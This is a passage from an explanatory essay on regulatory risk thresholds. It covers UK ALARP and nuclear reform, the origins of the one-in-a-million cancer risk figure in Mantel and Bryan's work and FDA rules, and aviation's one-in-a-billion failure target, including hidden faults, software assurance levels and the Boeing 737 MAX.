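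Fingleton considers the 0.02 figure far too strict. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds 0.08. The dose is small by comparison, but that does not make its derivation wrong. The figure follows from the linear model and the one-in-a-million line, so a critic has to reject one of them or argue that the line should not determine when a nuclear operator can stop reducing doses.

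His complaint about how people use the figure is stronger. In principle, an operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which may mean stopping short of the objective or going beyond it. Fingleton finds that in practice companies and inspectors treat the objectives as targets. An industry's improvement can also lead to stricter targets. When the regulator revised the principles in 2006, it lowered some dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

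### The dispute over "gross disproportion"

The courts have described the test inconsistently. Fingleton cites an early ruling in which the test was only whether precautions were disproportionate to the risk, and later ones that required gross disproportion. In Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011), a Supreme Court case about textile workers with damaged hearing, Lord Mance called the stricter wording "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that required only what was reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. The claim arose under an older factories law, so the case does not clearly settle the meaning of the 1974 Act.

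Fingleton, an economist who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, made two main proposals in November 2025. The first was that ministers should define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and direct regulators to treat any risk in the broadly acceptable region as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. The second was new legislation to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. In *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, the law firm Burges Salmon reads the second proposal as an attempt to give effect to Lord Mance's view.

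The proposed test would cover the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost of the precaution, any official guidance, and whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity. Including the last factor would be a substantial change, since ALARP does not explicitly count benefits to society such as low-carbon electricity. In its 2001 document, HSE left such matters to the government.

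There is a good economic argument for the change. At a disproportion factor of 10, an operator must spend up to £16.5 million to prevent a death that the government values at £1.65 million. If the same money could prevent several deaths on the roads or in hospitals, the stricter test leads to more deaths overall. Fingleton adds that other countries do not use gross disproportion.

The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* goes further and calls for an end to ALARP. The free-market think tank argues that a regulator takes the blame if an approved design fails, but loses nothing when it demands another change. It points to about 7,000 design changes at Hinkley Point C, and to similar reactors that cost 27 per cent less in France and 53 per cent less in Finland. The incentive argument is plausible, but the price comparison does not separate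 the effect of ALARP from differences in management, labour and supply chains.

The first argument for keeping the old test is that risk estimates can be wrong. If the true risk in the machine example were one in 1,000 and the guard halved it, the benefit would be £412,500, which is what the employer must already spend under a factor of 10. The margin therefore protects workers against a tenfold underestimate. They need this protection because the company usually produces the estimate and saves money if it is low, while its workers and neighbours bear the risk. A test of simple proportion would give them no such margin unless the risk assessment already contained one.

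Several observers also think the problem is how people apply the law. The Nuclear Institute, a professional body, told the taskforce in its *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce Call for Evidence NI response* that the framework was mostly proportionate but that regulators sometimes applied it disproportionately. ONR concedes that both companies and regulators have interpreted the duty in ways that led to disproportionate outcomes. Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against a new reactor in Suffolk, said in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that it considered regulation generally proportionate already.

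Fingleton's own examples support this view. He calls the alternatives to the spent fuel pool "grossly disproportionate", so the existing test would have ruled them out if properly applied. Changing the test would do little about inspectors who ask for too much or companies that would rather pay than argue. Clearer guidance and a quick way to challenge an inspector would probably do more, and would not reduce the margin for workers in dangerous jobs.

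### Where reform stands in late 2026

The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle. Its detailed response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), appeared in March and is more cautious than Fingleton about the framework. The government promised that an expert panel would examine how the nuclear sector applies the three regions and report by June, but it ruled out changes to HSE's framework and its indicative numbers, the linear model and the legal dose limits.

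The government still calls the 0.02 objective overly conservative, even though the figure follows from two things it has decided to keep. The panel could resolve this by advising that nuclear regulators should not derive dose targets from the one-in-a-million line. Its remit includes considering whether such derivations are appropriate.

The government's plans for gross disproportion are also ambiguous. In one passage it commits to defining "grossly disproportionate" in law, which suggests that the test will survive. In another it promises to clarify the legal definition of proportionality, taking account of Fingleton's suggestions. It planned to consult in summer 2026 and finish by the end of that year, without reducing protection for workers or the public. Until then, companies and regulators are working to agreed principles, set out in the UK government's *Ways of working principles to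 guide the application of ALARP and BAT* (BAT, or best available techniques, is the equivalent idea in environmental regulation).

By the end of September the programme was behind schedule. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Clarifications of how the government defines risk were more than 90 days late.

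The regulator, ONR, consulted on revised Safety Assessment Principles from 27 July to 18 September. The final version is expected in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). The review covers some of the Basic Safety Objectives, including those for radiation doses to workers and the public. ONR was supposed to take the panel's advice into account, but its consultation closed while the government's definitions were still overdue.

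ONR has also published a policy on good practice, in which it explains that the concept comes from regulators, not the law, and that inspectors can draw on sources ranging from official codes to international standards. According to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), ONR has revised its guidance on safety cases to help companies write clearer and more proportionate ones. The government expects to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time.

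HSE, which regulates most other workplaces, is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors. In June 2025 it announced that it was moving the tolerability framework to web pages and did not intend to change the framework's principles. The three lines therefore remain in place for other industries, regardless of any changes in the nuclear sector.

Besides delay, critics of the programme worry about regulatory independence and safety. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), ask how far it could weaken regulators' independence. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government is relying on assumptions instead of evidence and playing down the safety risks. Fingleton had already said that his review did not intend to weaken safety, and that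 simpler rules would let regulators concentrate on larger dangers.

### The American proposal to drop ALARA

Radiation rules around the world similarly require doses to be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ONR considers ALARA broadly equivalent to ALARP, although ALARP covers every kind of workplace risk, not just radiation doses. On 15 July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) describes the replacement as a "graded approach", and the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026) explains that companies would have to take stronger precautions as workers' doses approached the legal limit. The limits would not change. Public comments closed on 31 August, and in July the NRC expected to finish the rule within months.

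The proposal responds to a May 2025 executive order that required the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. The NRC kept the model and decided that the science did not support a threshold below which radiation is definitely safe.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh objects to ALARA mainly because it has no clear stopping point. In Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), he compares it to a road with a 55 mph limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Drivers, police officers and courts would all interpret that rule differently. But many American states impose a general duty of this kind by requiring drivers to go no faster than is reasonable in the conditions, even if that is below the posted limit.

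The agency expects doses to stay far below the limits anyway, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warns that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases. He points in particular to a change to the standards for radioactive emissions.

Keeping the linear model makes it harder to justify removing the duty to reduce doses below the limit. The American limit for workers is 50 millisieverts a year. At 5 per cent per sievert, each year's dose at that limit carries a one in 400 chance of fatal cancer, two and a half times the risk at Britain's upper line for workers. If the limit is the only firm requirement, a company could comply with it while exposing workers to a risk that HSE would call unacceptable. Britain's reforms would weaken the pressure on employers to go below the limits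 but keep their legal duty to do so.

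## The one-in-a-million threshold

Britain's threshold for broadly acceptable risk is one in a million a year. The best-known figure in American environmental regulation is also one in a million, but it usually means the chance of getting cancer over a lifetime, which makes it about seventy times stricter. US regulators took this figure from a rule on drug residues in meat, and the officials who wrote that rule had started from a lower figure in a 1961 paper on testing chemicals in mice.

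### "Virtual safety" in mice

Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traces the one-in-a-million figure to a request from the US health department to the National Cancer Institute. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, residues of a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in American cranberries, and the health secretary advised people not to buy them. His department then asked the institute which carcinogens were safe, and in what amounts. The institute's director passed the request to the biostatistician Nathan Mantel.

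Mantel and Bryan argued in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961) that no experiment can prove a chemical absolutely safe. If 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be 4.5 per cent, because at that risk about one such experiment in 100 would produce no tumours. A regulator who insists on absolute safety may treat such a result as proof and so accept a serious hazard.

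They suggested choosing a risk so low that it amounted to "virtual safety". Their example was one in 100 million, though they said that other arbitrary definitions would do. Demonstrating this directly would take about 460 million tumour-free mice, so they worked downwards from small experiments instead. For a dose that caused no tumours in 100 mice, the calculation was:

1. Find the highest risk consistent with the result at 99 per cent confidence, which is 4.5 per cent.
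2. Convert this risk and the target into distances from the middle of a bell curve. They lie 1.695 and 5.612 standard deviations out, so the gap is 3.917.
3. Assume that each tenfold cut in the dose closes one standard deviation of the gap. The safe dose is then the tested dose divided by 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

Mantel and Bryan thought the assumption in the last step was cautious, because risk usually fell faster than this in experiments. They admitted that nobody could test it at very low doses. Under a linear model like the one regulators use for radiation, risk falls only in proportion to the dose, and the safe dose is far smaller. The table shows how many times smaller than the tested dose it must be:

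| How risk falls with dose | Target of 1 in 100 million | Target of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan's assumption | 8,300 | 1,100 |
| In proportion to the dose | 4.5 million | 45,000 |

A regulator that used a linear model and a target of one in a million would be about five times stricter than one that used Mantel and Bryan's assumption and a target of one in 100 million. So a target means little unless the regulator also specifies how to calculate the risk.

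The paper was about method and gave no reason for choosing one in 100 million. According to Kelly, when Mantel was asked about the figure, he said, "We just pulled it out of a hat." *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens*, which later updated the method, kept the same figure in its worked example.

### The FDA's rule on animal drugs

American law prohibits giving food animals a drug that causes cancer, unless an approved test finds no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. In the early 1970s the most prominent case was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that made cattle grow faster. Whether a drug was allowed depended on the sensitivity of the test, because a crude test could miss small residues.

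The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore had to decide how sensitive a test must be. Its proposal in the Federal Register (1973) adopted Mantel and Bryan's procedure, except that it used the experiments themselves to estimate how fast risk fell as the dose decreased. The FDA called the resulting exposure level "arbitrary but conservative" and gave one in 100 million as an example of the risk.

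The final rule of February 1977 raised the permitted risk from one in 100 million to one in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* (2026), an anonymous research note, quotes the FDA's explanation from a revised proposal two years later. Many commenters had called the earlier limit unnecessarily strict, and the agency agreed that it restricted useful products without much benefit to public health. The FDA wanted the highest risk that would not significantly increase human cancer, so that companies could use the drugs Congress had meant to allow.

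This test narrows the choice but doesn't produce a number. People outside the FDA suggested lifetime risks from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The FDA found it difficult to choose between one in a million and one in 10,000, and took the more cautious figure. It had a good reason to choose some number openly, because earlier safety decisions had relied on fixed safety factors, such as dividing a harmless animal dose by a standard amount, without considering how much risk remained.

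The FDA's final rule of 1987 also used the figure to define "no residue". The FDA explained in 2002 that this definition let it count a residue as none even when the approved test detected it, provided the risk was below one in a million. The Justice Department concluded that the definition was "not legally supportable", according to the FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"*, and the agency dropped it.

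The one-in-a-million figure is still in force. The current rule, eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), defines "no residue" to mean that the test detects nothing, but requires the test to be sensitive enough to find any residue that would give the test animals a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. The figure is therefore again a specification for a laboratory method, as the FDA first intended.

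### Kelly's search for the origin

By 1991 American officials were using a one-in-a-million risk threshold for pesticides, incinerators, groundwater and hazardous waste sites. Kathryn Kelly of Delta Toxicology called federal and state agencies, the White House, environmental groups and two former heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ask where the number came from. None of the agencies could cite a source, and someone at a federal agency told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." One person thought the number was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another had assumed that people simply liked the phrase.

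Kelly concluded that the one-in-a-million figure had no sound scientific, social or economic basis as a cleanup goal for waste sites. The FDA had meant it as a level of "essentially zero" risk, below which a residue needed no further attention, but other agencies had made it the maximum risk they would accept. She compared this to a traffic authority that treats cars moving at less than one mile an hour as stationary, then makes one mile an hour the motorway speed limit.

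Her main point holds up, but the FDA's notices contradict some of the details. She reports that only two people commented on the threshold, whereas the agency described many comments on the 1973 figure. She also argues that the FDA never intended to define acceptable risk, yet in 1979 it used the words "acceptable risk level" to explain its choice. The agency had documented its reasons, even if nobody she telephoned knew them. Those were policy reasons concerning drugs for farm animals, however. A regulator who applies the figure to contaminated soil needs a separate argument, because the costs of meeting it are very different.

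Some lawmakers have wanted to make the figure a firm limit. *It's a question of balance* (Ochert, 2000) describes a bill before Congress around 1990 that would have immediately shut any factory that caused an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. The risk analyst John Graham was appalled, and pointed out that a newborn baby has about four chances in a million of being killed by a falling aeroplane. Congress did not pass the bill, but in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 it adopted a stricter standard for pesticide residues, which Turner (2011), a food lawyer, reads as allowing a cancer risk of no more than one in a million.

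### What one in a million can mean

The period over which the risk is measured matters most. A risk of one in a million every year for 70 years adds up to a lifetime risk of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁷⁰, which is almost exactly 70 in a million, or one in 14,300. A lifetime risk of one in a million, spread evenly over 70 years, is about one in 70 million a year. In a country of 340 million people, a lifetime limit of one in a million would allow about five extra cancers a year, while a yearly limit of one in a million would allow 340.

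Even regulators mix lifetime and yearly risks. In 1977 the FDA compared its one-in-a-million lifetime risk with the yearly risk of dying in a motor accident, which it gave as one in 4,000. The road risk looks 250 times larger, but over 70 years it adds up to about one in 57, which is 17,500 times larger, so the comparison made the FDA's case look much weaker than it was.

The same conversion makes the NRC's cancer objective look less strict. A yearly risk of two in a million near a reactor is about one in 7,000 over a lifetime, which is 140 times the FDA's figure. The NRC also counts only fatal cancers.

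A risk figure can also be a best estimate or an upper bound. In Mantel and Bryan's example, the observed tumour rate was zero and the upper bound was 4.5 per cent. American agencies usually calculate upper bounds for cancer, often for the person with the greatest exposure. If an analyst overstates the dose, the length of exposure and the potency of a chemical by a factor of five each, the final figure is 125 times too high. An upper bound of one in a million for cancer may therefore represent a much smaller danger than an engineer's best estimate of one in a million for an explosion. But an upper bound is only as reliable as its assumptions, and the choice between the two dose models above changes the result by a factor of 40 or more.

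The last distinction is between a threshold for ignoring a risk and a target for reducing one. Suppose the soil at an old factory gives its neighbours a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000. If one in a million is the threshold for ignoring risks, officials should examine the site and may then decide that cleaning it would cost too much. If it is a target, the owner must cut the risk tenfold whatever the cost. New Jersey made this distinction in its policy on waste incinerators. It treated added risks below one in a million as negligible and those above one in 10,000 as unacceptable, and judged those in between case by case.

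### The benzene decision and the EPA's range

Regulators often depart from one in a million, and the US Supreme Court has never required them to use it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, once aimed to reduce exposure to carcinogens as far as technology allowed. In 1980 the Court struck down its standard for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* summarises the decision as allowing OSHA to regulate only after finding that benzene posed a significant risk. The decision gave American agencies a strong reason to calculate risks before writing rules.

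Justice John Paul Stevens gave two examples in the lead opinion. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but a reasonable person might well see a one-in-1,000 chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour as significant. A one-in-a-million risk is 1,000 times larger than the first and 1,000 times smaller than the second. The decision therefore established that some risks are too small for OSHA to regulate, but left the agency to decide which ones.

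The EPA's 1990 plan for hazardous waste sites treats a range of lifetime cancer risks, from one in a million to one in 10,000, as generally acceptable, and officials may accept risks above one in 10,000 in some circumstances. One in a million is the "point of departure" for choosing a target at each site. Kelly quotes an EPA lawyer who helped draft the plan and argued that a single strict figure would have ruled out many clean-up methods before anyone could compare them.

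In practice, American agencies have often accepted risks at the higher end. Travis (1987) reviewed federal decisions on carcinogens and found "a surprising degree of consistency" in the risks that led to regulation. According to Kelly, the review covered 132 decisions, which implied a risk level of about one in 10,000. But she also reports that the EPA's target risks for arsenic alone differed by a factor of a million between regulations.

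### Arguments for and against ignoring small risks

Lawyers call a risk too small to regulate *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The practical argument for a threshold is that regulators have limited time. Without one, they might have to investigate every trace of every carcinogen, and chemists detect more traces whenever their instruments improve. A fixed threshold also lets a company know in advance what it has to show.

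Regulators can sometimes apply the one-in-a-million threshold without testing each chemical. Rulis (1987) plotted the potencies of 343 substances that cause cancer in animals when eaten, and found that they roughly followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. From such a curve, an agency can estimate how likely an untested substance is to exceed the threshold at a given dose, and focus on those that might.

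Mantel and Bryan's method also gives companies a reason to collect evidence, because the safe dose is higher when more mice are tested and none develops a tumour. If 1,000 mice remain free of tumours, the safe dose is about 1/1,000 of the tested dose, compared with 1/8,300 for 100 mice and 1/190,000 for ten.

One objection to a single threshold is that it ignores benefits. *Proposal for Toxicity-Testing of Drugs* opposes any fixed level and suggests that a risk of one in 100 might count as virtually safe for a cancer drug, while a decorative cosmetic might need a risk below one in 100 million. This is a good reason not to use one in a million as a limit, but a weaker reason not to use it to decide which risks to ignore. If the threshold only serves that second purpose, regulators can still approve a cancer drug above it after weighing the drug's benefits.

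A more serious problem is that small risks add up. A person exposed to 1,000 chemicals, each with a lifetime risk of one in a million, has a total risk of about one in 1,000 if the chemicals act independently. A regulator who examines them one at a time will ignore all of them. The total is probably lower, because few people receive the maximum dose of every chemical and the individual figures are usually upper bounds. But some chemicals may be more harmful in combination, which would raise the total.

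Like the NRC's cancer objective, a line based on individual risk doesn't depend on how many people are exposed. A waste site that gives 500 neighbours each a lifetime risk of one in 10,000 causes an expected 0.05 cancers, while a food additive that gives 340 million people each a risk of one in a million causes an expected 340. The regulator would examine the site and ignore the additive. The neighbours deserve some priority because each bears a hundred times the risk, but this hardly justifies ignoring the additive. A regulator could avoid this by ignoring a risk only when both the individual chance and the expected number of victims are small.

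## Aviation's one in a billion per flight hour

An aircraft manufacturer must show that any system failure that would kill several people is "extremely improbable". Regulators take this to mean a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for each such failure. Unlike the one-in-a-million cancer threshold, this number has a published derivation that starts from accident records.

### From accident records to a target

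The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the number's history in guidance it calls Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B. According to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators developed the reasoning for Concorde in the 1960s and then extended it to other aircraft. The calculation has three steps:

1. A serious accident happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
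2. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about 10 per cent of these accidents: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. An aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, so each one gets an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A failure condition is a dangerous state that one or more faults can produce, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. It counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually because the aircraft crashes.

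Some of these inputs are better supported than others. *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), cites "historical evidence" for the accident rate and gives the 10 per cent alongside it. The FAA describes the 10 per cent as a rough estimate. The JAA concedes that regulators assumed the figure of 100 failure conditions "arbitrarily".

The derivation also depends on the policy choice that systems on new aircraft should cause serious accidents no more often than systems on existing aircraft did. If regulators had required a tenfold improvement, the target would have been one in 10 billion per flight hour.

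They divided the total so that engineers could assess each failure condition separately. The Concorde standard limited all catastrophic failure conditions together to 10⁻⁷ per hour, so nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until engineers had analysed every system. With a fixed share for each failure condition, the engineers who design the brakes can finish their calculation without waiting for those who design the autopilot.

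However, the target no longer limits the total crash rate from system faults, which grows with the number of failure conditions. With 1,000 conditions, each at its limit, system faults alone would cause one crash per million hours, which is the rate from all causes that the derivation started with. Even with 100 conditions, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would have an expected 7.5 such crashes.

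Many failure conditions are probably much rarer than the limit allows. The FAA has kept the 1960s values because aircraft designed under the whole method, including its non-numerical parts, have been acceptably safe in service. It adds that the values are not its goals or expectations for accident rates.

The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to extend the figure of one in a billion per hour to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. The derivation assumed a large airliner with 100 failure conditions, so for an air taxi the figure is more a convention than a derived value.

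### The severity scale

Less serious failure conditions may happen more often. The FAA uses five classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
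| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do their job properly, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

From minor upwards, each class permits failures only a hundredth as often as the class below it. The manufacturer assigns the class before calculating any probability, by listing what each system does and working out what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned. Putting a failure one class too high or too low therefore makes the target a hundred times too strict or too lax.

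The figures in the table are approximate because data on component failures are rarely precise. For the two most severe classes, the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the figure, so a catastrophic failure condition at three in a billion per flight hour can still pass.

US regulations require catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable". The figure of one in a billion per flight hour appears only in guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply. If experience shows that a failure condition can happen, the FAA does not accept a calculation of one in a billion as proof that it is extremely improbable.

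### The single-failure rule

A separate rule predates the numeric target. Manufacturers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and must ensure that the result is not catastrophic. A valve that failed once in a trillion hours would be a thousand times better than the numeric target, but the design would still break the rule if that failure alone could destroy the aircraft.

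The FAA counts any group of faults as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. For example, if three flight computers share one power supply, losing that supply is a single failure that disables all three.

The main exception is for a failure that any experienced engineer would agree will not happen. The manufacturer may not use a probability to argue this, and the JAA held that years of service without the failure "can never be enough" to prove it.

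The rule also makes the numeric target more workable. Nobody could test one part for long enough to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, but engineers can measure a rate of one in 100,000 and then combine two or more independent parts to meet the target.

### Calculating the average probability per flight hour

The average probability per flight hour is the number of times a failure condition should occur over the life of all aircraft of one type, divided by their total flying hours. Manufacturers normally calculate it for an average flight. Suppose that an average flight lasts 2.5 hours, that an aircraft has two independent hydraulic pumps which each fail once in 100,000 hours, and that losing both would be catastrophic:

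- Chance that a particular pump fails during the flight: 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.
- Chance that both fail: (2.5 × 10⁻⁵)² = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰.
- Average probability per flight hour: 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 2.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This is four times better than the target, but only if both pumps work at take-off. Now suppose that the pumps are the same, but the second is a backup whose failure would stay hidden until its next inspection, and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours. On average it has gone 500 hours since its last inspection, so the chance that it has already failed is about 500 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.005. The average probability per flight hour becomes 10⁻⁵ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 50 times the target.

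Averaging can also hide a danger that exists for only part of a flight. Suppose a fault matters only at landing and would cause a crash on five flights in a billion. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so the design would meet the 10⁻⁹ target. In such cases, the FAA therefore has manufacturers divide the probability per flight by one hour instead, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the design fails.

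The result is only as accurate as its inputs, and estimates of these can differ widely. The FAA's list of accepted probabilities gives two values for how often a flight gets into a condition that requires a stall warning. The value from in-service observation is one flight in 100, and the value from Dutch research is four flights in a million. Choosing one value over the other could change a manufacturer's result by a factor of 2,500.

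### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

In August 2024 the FAA changed the regulation itself, mainly to deal with hidden faults, which nobody notices when they occur. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that the earlier rules did not prevent the agency from certifying an aircraft on which a hidden fault and one other fault could together cause a catastrophe.

An average of one in a billion per flight hour can hide a much higher risk on some flights. Suppose that a hidden fault is present on one flight in 100 and that a second fault occurs once in 10 million hours. The combination has a probability of 10⁻² × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. But on the 1 per cent of flights with the hidden fault, the second fault alone would cause a disaster, and the crew do not know that they are exposed to this risk.

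Since 26 September 2024, manufacturers of new designs have had to eliminate hidden faults that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, as far as is practical. Where they cannot, they must minimise how long the fault can last. Stricter conditions apply if two faults would be catastrophic together and either could stay hidden for more than one flight:

- The manufacturer must show that it cannot practically add further protection, such as a monitor that detects the fault.
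- The combined probability of the hidden faults that could pair with a given second fault must not exceed 1 in 1,000.
- Once a hidden fault is present, the remaining probability of catastrophe must not exceed about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

These limits apply in addition to the one-in-a-billion target. In one of the FAA's worked examples, the second fault has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the probability of the hidden fault can reach 4 in 1,000 between inspections. The probability of both occurring is one in a billion per 2.5-hour flight, which easily meets the average target per flight hour. The design still doesn't comply, because 4 in 1,000 is above the new limit. Inspecting the hidden part every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 would reduce that probability to 1 in 1,000.

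The FAA had originally wanted the rule to apply the 1-in-1,000 limit to every significant hidden fault. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would include faults that were dangerous only in combination with three or four others. Canadian and Brazilian regulators asked the FAA to use Europe's wording. The FAA agreed, and moved the wider limit into its guidance as one possible way to comply.

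An expert group recommended consistent criteria for all systems in May 2010. Europe adopted them in January 2020, and the United States followed more than four years later. The new rule also applies the same basic safety assessment to engines and most other systems, and turns the inspections that a safety case depends on into formal limitations that accompany the aircraft. The FAA's guidance replaced a 1988 version and added the "hazardous" class, which European regulators had always kept.

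### Software assurance levels

Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out, but a programming error is present from the first flight and causes trouble whenever the wrong combination of inputs occurs. The JAA concluded that nobody could feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors left in a finished program. Backup computers running the same program do not help, because they will make the same mistake. The FAA adds that, for complex systems, engineers may not even be able to list every state they would have to test.

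Regulators therefore give software no failure probability. They accept an industry standard called DO-178, which assigns each program an assurance level based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. The level determines how rigorously the developer must specify, review and test the program. In the 2011 edition, DO-178C, the levels are:

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives to meet | What tests must exercise |
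|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition's separate effect on each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the speed is low and the flaps are up. At Level C, one test in which the alarm sounds is enough, because it runs the alarm statement. Level B also needs a test in which the alarm stays silent. Level A needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the speed low, and one with only the flaps up.

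A program's Level A rating is evidence that its developers worked carefully, but it does not demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators believe, based on experience and judgment, that careful work produces safe software. Frontier AI developers could not follow the standard as it stands, because it requires engineers to trace each written requirement to the code that implements it, and an AI model learns most of its behaviour in training.

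### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it with the ordinary controls. Boeing did not change this classification when it later let MCAS move the tail much further at low speed.

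Regulators allow a major failure condition to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours and do not apply the single-failure rule to it. Boeing classed the MCAS failure as major, so it could let the system depend on one sensor. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the permitted frequency would have been 10,000 times lower, and the single-failure rule would have prohibited the design, however reliable the sensor was.

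The crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. On both flights, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots dealt with a shaking control column and several other warnings. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted nose-down movement in a simulator, but without the sensor fault that would cause it, so the test pilots faced a simpler emergency than the two crews did.

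Small changes to the assumption about pilots would have changed the result. If a major failure happens once in 100,000 hours and pilots fail to correct it one time in 1,000, the probability of a crash is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target. The calculation meets the target only if pilots fail less than one time in 10,000.

Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions followed industry guidelines and that, given those assumptions, the design met the certification requirements. But a congressional inquiry found in 2020 that Boeing had received a warning from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the outcome catastrophic. That warning makes it harder to see the case as an honest error in the method. A manufacturer that assigns its own severity classes has a financial reason to prefer lower ones, so the regulator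 has to check the classification at least as carefully as the arithmetic.

Congress responded with a law in 2020, so the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. Manufacturers should confirm that crews will notice a warning and have time to act, and should consider what happens if they act late or not at all. Manufacturers now have to do more to justify assuming that the crew will respond correctly, which is the assumption that failed on the 737 MAX. But they may still use it in the calculation if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

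### What the number leaves out

The target covers only the tenth of serious accidents that the original derivation attributed to aircraft systems. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on mistakes by pilots or mechanics, so it asks manufacturers to make such mistakes less likely and less harmful through good design. EASA, the European regulator, notes in guidance published with its *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* that crew performance and error are significant factors in most accidents involving large aircraft. An aircraft could therefore do far better than the target requires and still crash mainly for reasons the target does not cover.

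The calculation includes weather only in combination with a system fault. The FAA lets manufacturers assume that a severe gust occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and they can multiply this by the probability that a system designed to cope with gusts has failed. The target does not cover a storm that brings down an aircraft whose systems all work. It also excludes failures of evacuation slides and emergency lighting, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a probability. Engine parts that burst through their casing are excluded too, because separate rules cover them.

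The FAA also excludes sabotage and similar deliberate acts from the outside events that manufacturers must consider. The method could not easily include them, because it reaches very small numbers by multiplying the probabilities of independent faults. Two pumps that each fail once in 100,000 hours will almost never both fail by chance on the same flight, but a saboteur who can reach one may well disable both.

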